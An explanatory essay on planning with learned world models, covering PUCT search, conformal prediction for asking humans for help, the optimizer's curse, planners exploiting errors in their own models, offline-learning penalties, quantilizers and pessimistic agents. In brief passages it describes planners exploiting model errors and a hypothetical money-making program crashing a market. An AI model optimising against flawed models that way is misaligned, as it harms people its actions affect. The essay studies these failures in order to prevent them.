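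Later game programs used a learned policy, a network trained to judge which moves are promising. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) credits the resulting rule, PUCT, to Rosin in 2011, with refinements by Silver and colleagues in 2017. At each point in the tree, the planner picks the action *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far for the action, *P*(*a*) is the policy's prior probability for it, *N*(*a*) is how often the planner has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries across all actions, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is largest for likely actions that the planner has seldom tried. The game-playing program AlphaZero used this rule with the true rules of the game, and its successor MuZero used it with a world model it had learned.

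A good policy reduces the number of states a planner has to visit. *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery* (2025) compared PUCT with random selection in a search for distinct high-scoring solutions. To find 4 solutions, PUCT visited 4,816 states and random selection visited 5,734. To find 16, PUCT visited 20,816 states, about a third fewer than the 30,754 that random selection visited.

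### How a good move gets missed

PUCT multiplies the bonus by the prior, so a very low prior can hide a good move. Suppose a planner has two moves. The familiar one is worth 0.5, and every simulation of it gives exactly that. The surprising one is really worth 0.9, but the planner values it at 0 until it has tried it. Let *c* be 2 (all these numbers are invented). The planner first tries the surprising move when

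2 × *P* × √*N* > 0.5 + 2 × (1 − *P*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*)

where *P* is the surprising move's prior. The wait depends heavily on *P*:

| Prior for the surprising move | Simulations before the planner first tries it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | About 810 |
| 0.001 | About 64,500 |
| 0.0001 | About 6.3 million |
| 0 | It never tries it |

Once the prior is small, dividing it by ten means the planner needs about a hundred times as many simulations before it tries the move, because the bonus grows only with the square root of *N*. With a prior of 0.01, a planner that runs 800 simulations per turn would miss the surprising move, while UCT would have tried it by the second simulation.

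If the planner starts an untried move at a value of 0.5, the same as the familiar one, the wait before it tries a move with a prior of 0.001 drops to about 1,000 simulations. A designer can also set a minimum prior for every move, but the planner then uses some simulations on bad moves. Neither change helps with a move that isn't in the tree.

PUCT is more a practical rule than a theoretical one, and *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) notes that its bonus departs from UCB1, the better-founded rule on which UCT is based. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes newer planners that choose branches at random from an improved version of the policy. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024), which searches for working computer programs, reports that when a language model supplies the prior, PUCT's performance relies heavily on the quality of the model's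 probabilities.

### Very large sets of actions

A robot arm can move to infinitely many positions. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) points out that with infinitely many actions, UCT would never try the same one twice, because there is always an untried one. It would simulate each action it tried only once, so it would have no reliable estimate for any of them.

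Progressive widening limits the number of actions considered at each point in the search tree and raises the limit as the search goes on. A common limit is *k* × *N*^α, where *N* is the number of visits to that point and the designer chooses *k* and α. With *k* = 2 and α = 0.5, the planner considers up to 20 actions after 100 visits and up to 200 after 10,000. The average number of visits per action rises from 5 to 50, so the estimates improve even as the planner adds actions. *A0C* (2018), which brought the method to AlphaZero-style search, traces it to Coulom (2007), who used a logarithmic limit with finite lists of moves.

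Widening controls how many actions enter the tree, so the planner needs another way to choose which ones. If one action in 1,000 is good, 200 random draws include a good one only 18% of the time. According to the 2017 work on continuous spaces, widening works especially well when the planner tries a set of preferred actions first. *Marginal Utility for Planning in Continuous or Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2020) trains a generator to propose actions that each add value to the rest of the list. Search did better with these than with actions sampled from an ordinary policy, which may all be similar.

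### From games to robots

Some early systems used world models mainly for training. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn entirely inside a simulation generated by its own networks, and the later Dreamer systems also learned from simulated experience (reviewed in Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). MuZero instead searched its model each time it had to choose an action. A planner that searches can respond to an unusual situation, but it needs more computation for each choice.

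Many current robot planners also search when it is time to act, though usually without a tree. In the cross-entropy method, the planner samples hundreds of action sequences, scores them with the world model, and samples again near the best ones. A newer approach starts from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. This network proposes a few action sequences, and the planner uses the world model to choose among them.

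*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a network that proposes actions, with and without a world model to choose among them, on 16 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The network succeeded 65% of the time alone and 77% when the world model chose among eight proposals. The world model also needed images of nearby subgoals, which the researchers took from expert demonstrations. An untrained world model given the same images did worse than the network alone, so the gain came from the trained model's predictions and not just from the subgoals.

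### Language models as proposers

A language model can propose actions for tasks where nobody has listed the possible moves, such as using a website or repairing a program. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), the language model proposes several actions in order of preference, a world model predicts what the agent would see after each, and the language model scores the predictions. If any prediction fails, the agent takes the first action on the list. The agent in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) may instead combine its proposals into a new action after seeing their scores. It can also propose actions that gather information or recover from a mistake.

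Some agents sample several actions at once. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) tested agents that imagine one plan and branch off from it at particular steps. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tested agents that wait for an action to fail and then edit it.

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, a single model that proposes actions, draws pictures of their results and decides what to do. One of its test environments is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers trained several versions on ordinary two-box puzzles. They then tested them on puzzles where a mistake shows up only later ("deadlock") or where one choice is critical ("fork"). The agent had to plan the whole solution without seeing the real board again. The table gives success rates:

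| Version | Deadlock: 2, 3 and 4 boxes | Fork: 2, 3 and 4 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only, with no imagined boards | 12%, 5%, 1% | 15%, 2%, 1% |
| One imagined plan | 22%, 39%, 27% | 87%, 34%, 22% |
| One plan, with alternatives to single steps | 30%, 39%, 32% | 84%, 39%, 32% |
| Two whole plans compared | 60%, 48%, 24% | 93%, 46%, 22% |

In most columns, imagining the boards at all gave the biggest gain. Comparing whole plans helped with two and three boxes but not with four, perhaps because errors build up over longer imagined plans. Checking alternatives to single steps helped most on four-box forks and made little or no difference on several of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no special training for these puzzles, solved 74% of two-box deadlocks, more than any version did, but only 19% of four-box deadlocks.

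In the game Pacman, comparing plans raised success from 22% to 54% on a small grid with four pieces of food. The agent that followed one plan tended to collect the nearest food first and then find a ghost blocking its way to the rest. An agent that compared plans could see that starting with the food further away was safer.

*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) studies edits to failed actions. For example, a language model searching a database for people aged at least 18 might write "age > 18", which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The system proposes up to four small edits, runs each from a copy of the original state, and stores those that improve the result. The "world model" here is a test suite, a proof checker or a similar tool, so the system observes each edit's actual effect instead of predicting it. On later tasks, a trained selector decides whether to show the language model one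 of the stored corrections.

With the model gpt-oss-120b, the method improved two kinds of agent on all 12 benchmarks, by an average of 12.6 percentage points. For one agent, the mean score over four areas (mathematics, coding, database queries and logic problems) rose from 39.0 to 57.5. Generating extra answers to each new task scored only 37.5, despite using 9.4 million tokens compared with the method's 4.4 million. Those totals exclude training the selector. The method also did worse than another form of memory in 5 of 16 comparisons. A stored correction can also do harm. For example, changing ">" to "≥" is a mistake when the next request asks for people strictly above 18.

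The edits in *COUNTERMEM* come from earlier tasks, so its results don't show how well an agent would do if it tested alternatives to the action it is considering. An agent often can't run such tests anyway, because it can't undo a failure such as a broken bowl the way it can reset a program.

### Whether the proposals include a good action

A planner can choose only from the actions it proposes. If each proposal has an independent 10% chance of being good, eight proposals include at least one good one 57% of the time, and sixteen do so 81% of the time. But a model's proposals are seldom independent, and adding near-copies of a bad one barely increases the chance of including a good one.

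Alrasheed and colleagues found that success stopped rising after sixteen proposals on seven of their tasks. Their world model achieved 82% of the gain they got by scoring the same proposals with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, so more accurate predictions could add only a little. On variations of familiar tasks, choosing among eight proposals raised success from 25% to 49%. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because the network's proposals were all poor.

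When Agima planned five moves at a time on four-box Sokoban puzzles, it solved 40% of them. It solved only 1% when blank pictures replaced its imagined boards, so it was clearly using the imagined boards. With perfectly accurate pictures it still solved only 43%, so most of its remaining failures came from the moves it proposed or how it evaluated them. In Pacman, accurate pictures raised success from 37% to 81%, so inaccurate predictions were the main problem there.

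Asking the same model again may not produce new ideas. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) asked a language model the same multiple-choice question about a robot's next step 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. In some cases, the model never picked the right answer.

A designer can build in variety instead. *SAGE* (2026) trains its proposer to represent several distinct ways of reaching a subgoal, then draws each whole sequence from one of them. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, for example, a blend of the two would take it into the obstacle.

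Considering a good action doesn't help a planner if its world model can't tell that action apart from a bad one. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, give the example of a corridor with repeated wall patterns, where turning left or right produces nearly the same image but leads somewhere different. They trained a world model to separate futures that look alike but end differently. The success rate was 74.6% on a task of pushing hidden objects and 78.9% in a maze, compared with 65.1% and 67.3% for the best of five other models. The training used simulator labels of how each sequence turned out, which are harder to get in the real world.

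### Knowing when to ask a person

A planner that is unsure which of its proposals is right can ask someone. Ren and colleagues decide when it should ask by using conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting a threshold from past cases. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

The language model proposes four actions, and the system adds a fifth entry, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each entry a confidence score. To set the threshold, the researchers collect calibration cases in which they know the correct entry and record the model's score for it. In an invented example, they have 19 cases and accept a 10% chance of leaving out the correct entry, so they set the threshold at the second-lowest of the 19 scores, 0.12.

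In a new case, the robot keeps every entry that scores at least 0.12. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and everything else less than 0.12, it keeps both bowls and asks which one the person meant. If it keeps only one entry, it acts without asking.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its correct entry is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The robot drops that entry only if its score is below the second-lowest of the 19, so it must be one of the two lowest of the 20. The chance of this is at most 2/20, or 10%. In general,

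P(the robot keeps the correct entry) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate the designer chose. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. If it is poor, the robot keeps more entries and asks more often. In the kitchen experiment, it asked for help in 67% of cases with one language model and 86% with another, GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters of the multiple-choice list.

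For a task with several steps, each calibration case gets the lowest score that the correct action received at any step. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses the same method. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, Ren and colleagues set a target success rate of 75%. The robot completed 74% of the tasks, needing help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. When it never asked for help, it completed 38%. A robot that always asked for help could meet any target, so the amount of help matters as much as the success rate.

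*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that checks a robot's actions as it works. The guarantee has several limits, whichever model supplies the scores:

- It is an average over cases. A robot with a 90% guarantee could be right in nearly every easy case and wrong in most of the hard ones.
- New cases must resemble the calibration cases. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators among the things that break this resemblance.
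- The people who help must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out what it chooses. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.
- The robot can't keep an action that it never proposed.

The fifth entry, "an option not listed here", partly deals with the last of these. It is the correct entry when the list omits the correct action, and a person who sees it can supply that action. This works only if the model gives the entry enough confidence, which requires it to detect that its list is incomplete, and if the calibration cases include enough omissions like the ones the robot will meet.

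A small change in conditions weakens the guarantee only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a different use of the method, that if the probability of any kind of case changes by at most ρ, the guarantee falls by at most ρ. If ρ is 0.05, for example, a 90% guarantee would still be at least 85%. However, ρ is hard to know for conditions that nobody has met yet.

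In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman (2026) suggests a way to handle changes that a robot can observe, such as heavier traffic. A generative model produces artificial cases for the current traffic density, and the planner calibrates on them, adding an extra margin in case the generator is wrong. The method doesn't cover changes in things that nobody thought to observe.

### Where to spend the simulations

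A planner with a fixed computing budget can simulate more alternatives or follow each one further. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that longer simulations reveal later consequences but also include more of the model's errors, which can change how the planner ranks the alternatives.

Simulating too few steps ahead can be just as bad. Alrasheed and colleagues let a planner simulate five steps ahead with the real simulator, so its predictions were perfect. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. The planner favoured actions that brought it closer to the target within five steps, so it undervalued necessary detours, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping. With their learned world model, extending the simulations from five steps to thirty raised success from 30% to 47% without extra computation. Providing nearby subgoals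 from an expert raised it to 76%.

How far ahead a planner should simulate depends on the situation. *RISE* (2026) tested a driving planner with imagined futures of zero to four steps. The planner did best with zero steps in 1,248 scenes, with three in 4,036 and with four in 2,180. Going from zero to four steps lowered the average score from 89.9 to 88.4 in the scenes where zero was best, and raised it from 88.5 to 91.1 in those where four was best. The researchers sorted the scenes by which length had scored best, so some of this difference was bound to appear. Still, their examples make sense, with the planner needing no imagined future on open roads and a long one around crowds of pedestrians.

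A more ambitious proposal is to choose futures by whether they could change the decision. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car turning left across traffic with its view blocked. The most likely future is a clear road, but a pedestrian might step out. Suppose turning now is worth 10 if the road is clear and −1,000 if a pedestrian appears, while creeping forward for a better view is worth 6 in both cases (the values are invented). If the planner simulates only the clear road, it turns. If it also considers the pedestrian, with a probability of 2%, turning is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so it creeps forward. Creeping is better whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above about 0.4%.

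Ma and colleagues suggest testing whether a branch matters by removing it and comparing the actions again. The designer has to specify how to reassign the removed branch's probability, since this can affect the result. By this test, the conservationist should spend more effort working out whether the moth eats native plants than exactly how fast it eats the pear.

A simulated future must also be credible. Because a language model can invent endless dangers, Ma and colleagues require each one to be supported by current observations, tested estimates of uncertainty, relevant past episodes or limited variations on known conditions. The planner should also include the most likely future. If important uncertainty remains before an irreversible action, the planner should look again, wait or use a safe backup.

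Ma and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, and they don't show that a car built this way would be safer. They list how to measure a branch's relevance as an open problem. Researchers have tested some related ideas on narrower tasks. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) found that imagining extra views for every question about a scene wasted computation and sometimes misled the system. It proposes imagining them only when needed.

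Agima provides some evidence that a system can learn which futures to simulate. It received further training on three-box Sokoban, with a reward only for solving the puzzle. Before this training, when it imagined a second plan, the first had failed in imagination only 32% of the time. After training, this rose to 100%. The version that checks single steps opened a larger share of its branches at points where a wrong move would make the puzzle unsolvable, without imagining more boards in total. In Sokoban, though, the agent always finds out whether it succeeded and can fail thousands of times, which a car learning about pedestrians can't do outside a simulator.

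A planner can be wrong about which branches matter, much as PUCT can use an inaccurate prior for a move. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend reserving some computation for branches the planner has overlooked. This helps only if the world model can represent the overlooked danger, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

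## Correcting for model error when picking the best option

An agent normally picks the option with the highest score. That option may have come top because it is good or because the agent overestimated it, so its score tends to be too high even when the scores are right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. The overestimate grows with the number of options, which is a drawback of the advice to look for more of them.

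### Why the top score is too high

Suppose that every option is really worth 0, and that the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of several usually isn't:

| Number of options | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
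| 1,000 | 3.24 |

With two options, we can work out the figure by hand. The larger of two estimates is their average plus half the gap between them. Their average is 0 in the long run, and the gap has a standard deviation of √2, so its average size is 2/√π. The larger estimate is therefore 1/√π, or about 0.56, on average. For *n* options, the chance that every estimate falls below some value *v* is F(*v*)ⁿ, where F(*v*) is the chance that a single estimate does. With 100 options, this chance reaches one half when *v* is about 2.46.

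The curse doesn't depend on normal errors or equal values. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let C be the option the agent chooses and B the option that is really best. Then

(estimate of C − value of C) ≥ (estimate of C − value of B) ≥ (estimate of B − value of B)

The first step holds because B is worth at least as much as C, and the second because C has the highest estimate. If the estimates are right on average, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference, which is the agent's disappointment, averages zero or more.

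The disappointment is smaller when the options differ clearly in value, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. It averages 0.54 for three options worth −1, 0 and 1, and 0.21 for options worth −2, 0 and 2, compared with 0.85 when all three are equally good. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the two unequal cases, but *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced these low figures to a mistake in the simulation.

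Errors that the options share do less harm than independent errors. If the conservationist misjudges what cleared farmland is worth, for example, she misjudges every way of clearing it. Suppose two equally good options each have an even chance of looking too good or too bad by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time. If the errors always match, this falls to 50%, and the estimate for the chosen option is right on average.

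When all the estimates are equally reliable, and the agent has no other reason to favour one option, the top one is still its best bet. The choice itself suffers when some options are less well understood than others. Suppose that uprooting is worth exactly 20 and the conservationist knows it. She also considers some untested remedies, all of them really worthless, and her estimates of these have errors with a standard deviation of 10 (these numbers, like the others about her in this section, are invented):

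| Untested remedies considered | Chance that she picks one | Average real value of her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 19.5 |
| 10 | 21% | 15.9 |
| 30 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.0 |

California's transport department usually gives a highway contract to the lowest bidder, so it chooses the lowest estimate of the cost. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) examines 5,610 of these projects from 2000 to 2014. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion and the final payments totalled $27.65 billion. The paper attributes 67% of the $2.77 billion overrun to selection among uncertain bids and 24% to bids that were too low in general, and leaves 9% unexplained.

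The 95% confidence intervals for the two shares are wide, at 49–82% and 0–45%. The split also assumes that the 131 projects with only one bidder, where no selection took place, have the same kind of errors as the rest. But the split affects what the department should do. In Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's simulations, an analyst who looked only at winning options blamed all of the disappointment on biased estimates. If the department made the same mistake and responded by training or punishing the estimators, most of the problem would remain.

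### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent would have expected before the analysis. If values and errors are both normally distributed, and the estimates are right on average, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + *k* × (estimate − prior mean), where *k* = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

The prior mean is the average value of options of this kind, σ is the standard deviation of their real values, and τ is the standard deviation of the error in this estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer *k* is to 0 and the further the estimate moves towards the prior mean.

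Suppose the conservationist believes that pest control methods are worth 20 on average, with a σ of 30. She estimates the moth at 67, with a τ of 15. Someone suggests an imported beetle, which she estimates at 90, but nobody has studied it much, so its τ is 60.

Moth: *k* = 900/(900 + 225) = 0.8, so the corrected estimate is 20 + 0.8 × 47 = 57.6

Beetle: *k* = 900/(900 + 3,600) = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 34

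The moth is the better choice, even though the beetle had the higher score. If the prior and the error sizes are right, an agent that chooses by corrected estimates will not be disappointed on average, however many options it compares. When every option has the same prior and the same τ, the correction lowers the top score without changing the ranking.

The weak point of this correction is the prior. If methods of pest control varied much more than the conservationist thinks, with a σ above about 82, the beetle would stay ahead. An organisation that has run hundreds of similar projects can estimate σ from its records, but someone facing one unusual decision has to guess. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that results can be especially sensitive to the prior when the same data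 are used to pick the winner and measure it. They let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments, which makes a poor prior less damaging.

Ben-Haim, who also asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from, prefers a method that doesn't need them. The agent sets the least it would accept and asks how wrong an estimate could be before the option fell short:

robustness = (estimate − least acceptable value)/(size of a typical error)

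If the conservationist needs at least 20, the moth scores 47/15 = 3.1 and the beetle 70/60 = 1.2, so she should choose the moth. If she needs 65, the moth scores 0.13 and the beetle 0.42. The beetle scores higher once she needs more than about 59. This method suits someone with a definite target, such as a farmer who must cover a loan, but they still have to judge how large a typical error is.

### Planners that find errors in their world models

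A planner that searches a world model may compare thousands of action sequences, many of them unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model wrongly predicts a very good result for one of these unfamiliar sequences, a thorough search is likely to find it. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces related worries to control theory in the 1990s and the phrase to work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018 and Michael Janner and colleagues in 2019.

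*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves that the error in a plan's predicted total reward can grow with the square of the plan's length. Suppose the predicted state drifts another 0.01 from the real state at each step, and each predicted reward is off by as much as the predicted state. The total reward error is then 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 0.55 after ten steps and 4.65 after thirty.

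*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines when such errors change which plan looks best. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks one policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) above another that is actually better. If an agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, every model whose ranking differs from the true one will reverse some pair of policies, except models that rate all policies as equally good. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent these reversals.

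This sounds worse than it is, because the reversal could be tiny. The paper therefore also asks when a model can't reverse two policies by more than some tolerance ε, meaning that each policy beats the other by more than ε, one in the model and the other in reality. Let each step's reward be between 0 and 1, and let δ be the most by which the model gets the probability of any next event wrong. The guarantee holds if the agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that it cares about, is at most

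H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times as accurate raises H only to 101. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions and describes the worst case. Looking beyond the safe horizon can still give better results on average, and Alrasheed and colleagues' planner did better with thirty steps than with five.

Evidence is mixed on how often planners exploit errors in their models. In one example from *pico-WAM* (2026), two models each chose a plan from the same 256 candidates for moving a block, and neither plan moved it. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner tested predicted more reward than it got, by 2.05 to 2.19 points when planning ten steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at thirty. But the researchers had expected this kind of excess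 because of how they trained the value estimates. A planner that combined sampling with gradient ascent might have been better at finding errors, but it showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did.

In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted reward was close to actual reward on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, though the researchers note that their models of other tasks may be less accurate. Average accuracy can also mislead. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) found that errors in predicted reward in Atari games were concentrated at the few moments when the player scores or the game ends. In the submarine game Seaquest, correcting three steps around a reward removed almost all of the error, while correcting three random steps removed little. A designer who checks only whether the predicted pictures look right could easily miss these errors.

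### Learning from fixed data

An agent that can act in the world eventually discovers its overestimates, because it tries the actions and gets worse results than it predicted. An agent that learns only from records can't test its predictions this way. This is the usual situation in medicine, where a hospital has years of records but can't let a program experiment on patients.

Suppose the records include many cases of one treatment, worth 50, and none of eight others, each worth 30. A network estimates the values of those eight by extrapolating from the treatments it has seen, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of these estimates will average about 58. An agent that picks the treatment with the highest estimate will choose an untried one 75% of the time, so its choices will be worth 35 on average, compared with 50 if it always chose the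 treatment in the records.

With a sequence of decisions, the errors also spread. Many methods estimate an action's value as

reward now + γ × (highest estimate in the next situation)

where γ, a number up to 1, discounts later rewards. An overestimate in the next situation therefore raises the estimate for the action that leads there, and then for the one before that. If taking the highest estimate adds 2 points of error at every step and γ is 1, an action ten steps earlier looks 20 points too good.

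Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup demonstrated the problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019). They trained two agents with the same method on the same stream of data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent did much worse because nothing in the data corrected its mistakes about actions it would have preferred.

### Staying close to the data

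Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was to limit the agent to actions like those in the records. A simpler version, which Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu proposed in 2021, subtracts a penalty for moving away from them. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

(predicted value of *a*) − α × (*a* − recorded action)²

Suppose doctors have only given doses of about 2, and a model predicts 10 points of benefit for each unit of dose, without limit. The best dose under the formula is 2 + 5/α, so the agent recommends 3 when α = 5 and 7 when α = 1. Without the penalty, it recommends the largest dose available.

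*Back on Track* (2026) uses a planner to rescue a robot's existing policy when it gets into trouble, and describes a trade-off in choosing which actions to consider. If the planner considers only actions close to the policy's own, it may not find a correction, but the model's predictions may be badly wrong for unfamiliar actions. Sampling around the policy's action reduced the planner's exploitation of model errors but didn't eliminate it. Distance from the policy's action is also only a rough guide to model error, so a limit on distance can exclude actions whose outcomes the model predicts well. And if the policy's decisions are poor, an agent that stays close to them can't improve on them much.

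### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A second remedy penalises an action for how uncertain the model is about it:

(predicted value) − λ × (uncertainty of the prediction)

Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced a version for learned world models in *MOPO* (2020), in which the planner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward at every step. A common measure of this uncertainty is the disagreement among several models trained on the same data from different random starting points.

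With an uncertainty of 15 for the moth and 60 for the beetle, λ = 1 gives the moth 67 − 15 = 52 and the beetle 90 − 60 = 30. The beetle wins only if λ is below about 0.51. Shrinkage also lowers the beetle's high score, but it treats poor scores differently. If the beetle's estimate were −50, shrinkage with *k* = 0.2 would raise it to 6, since a bad estimate from weak evidence may also be a mistake. The penalty with λ = 1 would lower it to −110. The penalty is meant to treat a poorly understood action as worse than it probably is, so it doesn't give the most accurate estimate.

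Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of model error. Models trained on the same records can make the same wrong prediction about an untried action, and the penalty is then small because they agree. λ can also be hard to choose. A designer can usually tune it in a simulator, but an agent restricted to fixed data can't try several values and see which works.

### Sampling instead of maximising

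Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to stay near familiar behaviour in *Quantilizers* (2016). A maximiser finds the highest-scoring action, even if no person would have thought of it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market, which might crash the market because nobody had told it that crashes are bad.

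A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those that a competent trader might take. It ranks them by predicted value, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability. Since it discards everything outside the top *q* and scales up the rest to fill the gap, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

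expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is. Suppose one action in 10,000 in the trusted distribution secretly causes a disaster with a cost of a million, so the expected cost is 100. Let the predicted values be normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10:

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average predicted value | Chance of disaster, at most | Expected cost, at most |
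|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 67.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 76.7 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 83.7 | 0.1 | 100,000 |

The expected harm from a quantilizer equals the limit if the disastrous action is among those it keeps, and is zero otherwise. A maximiser would be certain to take that action if it had the highest score. Each time *q* falls by a factor of ten, the limit on expected harm rises tenfold while the predicted value rises by less than before, so a moderate *q* often makes sense.

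The bound is useful only if disasters are rare enough under the trusted distribution. If 1% of the traders' actions cause disasters and *q* is 0.01, every action the quantilizer keeps could be one of them. Repeated choices also weaken the bound. If a disaster requires a particular series of ten choices, and the agent quantilizes each choice separately with *q* = 0.1, the series can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans instead keeps the factor at ten, but it requires a trusted distribution over plans.

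*when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. Quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result if the effects that nobody scored can only make things worse, but that guarantee doesn't apply if those effects could also be very good.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

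The third remedy for model error is to keep a set of models and judge each action by the one in which it does worst:

value of an action = the lowest value it has in any model in the set

Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked this out for Markov decision processes in 2005. They let each transition probability lie anywhere within a margin of error. Rahul Kidambi and colleagues adapted the idea to learning from fixed data in *MOReL* (2020). In their planner's model, any step with predictions that are too uncertain leads to a dead end with a bad reward, so the planner avoids it.

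Cohen and Hutter (2020) object in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that the 2005 approach requires roughly accurate probabilities everywhere, which an agent could learn only by experiencing the failures it should avoid. Their agent starts with a probability for every model in a very large class and updates these probabilities as it learns. It then collects models, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β, and takes the action whose worst case among those models is best.

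Releasing the moth is worth 67 in the conservationist's own model (probability 0.9) and −200 in the ecologist's (probability 0.1), while uprooting is worth 20. If β is 0.85, the set contains only her own model, so she releases the moth. If β is 0.95, the set contains both models and the worst case for release is −200, so she keeps uprooting. Averaging the two models favoured release, so the more pessimistic rule reverses that choice too.

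Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause any event that has never happened before, even if its designers can't describe the event. The argument has four steps:

1. Take the true model, and let E be an event that has never happened, such as some catastrophe.
2. Construct a second model that matches the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.
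3. As long as E hasn't happened, both models predict the evidence equally well, so the second keeps a fixed share *c* of the true model's probability.
4. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the set. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible, so the agent does something else or asks for help.

The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

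1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the true model's probability at the start. Suppose *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001. For a 99% guarantee, β has to be 0.9999999. With a β of 0.99 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could first watch someone else act for a long time, which would raise *w*. If *w* reached 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

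The agent can ask a mentor, either a person or a safe program, to choose for it. It is more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case, and it always asks when every action has a worst-case value of zero. If the true model is in the agent's class of models, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking. This guarantee doesn't cover catastrophes that the mentor causes, and there is no practical way to run the agent except with very simple classes of models.

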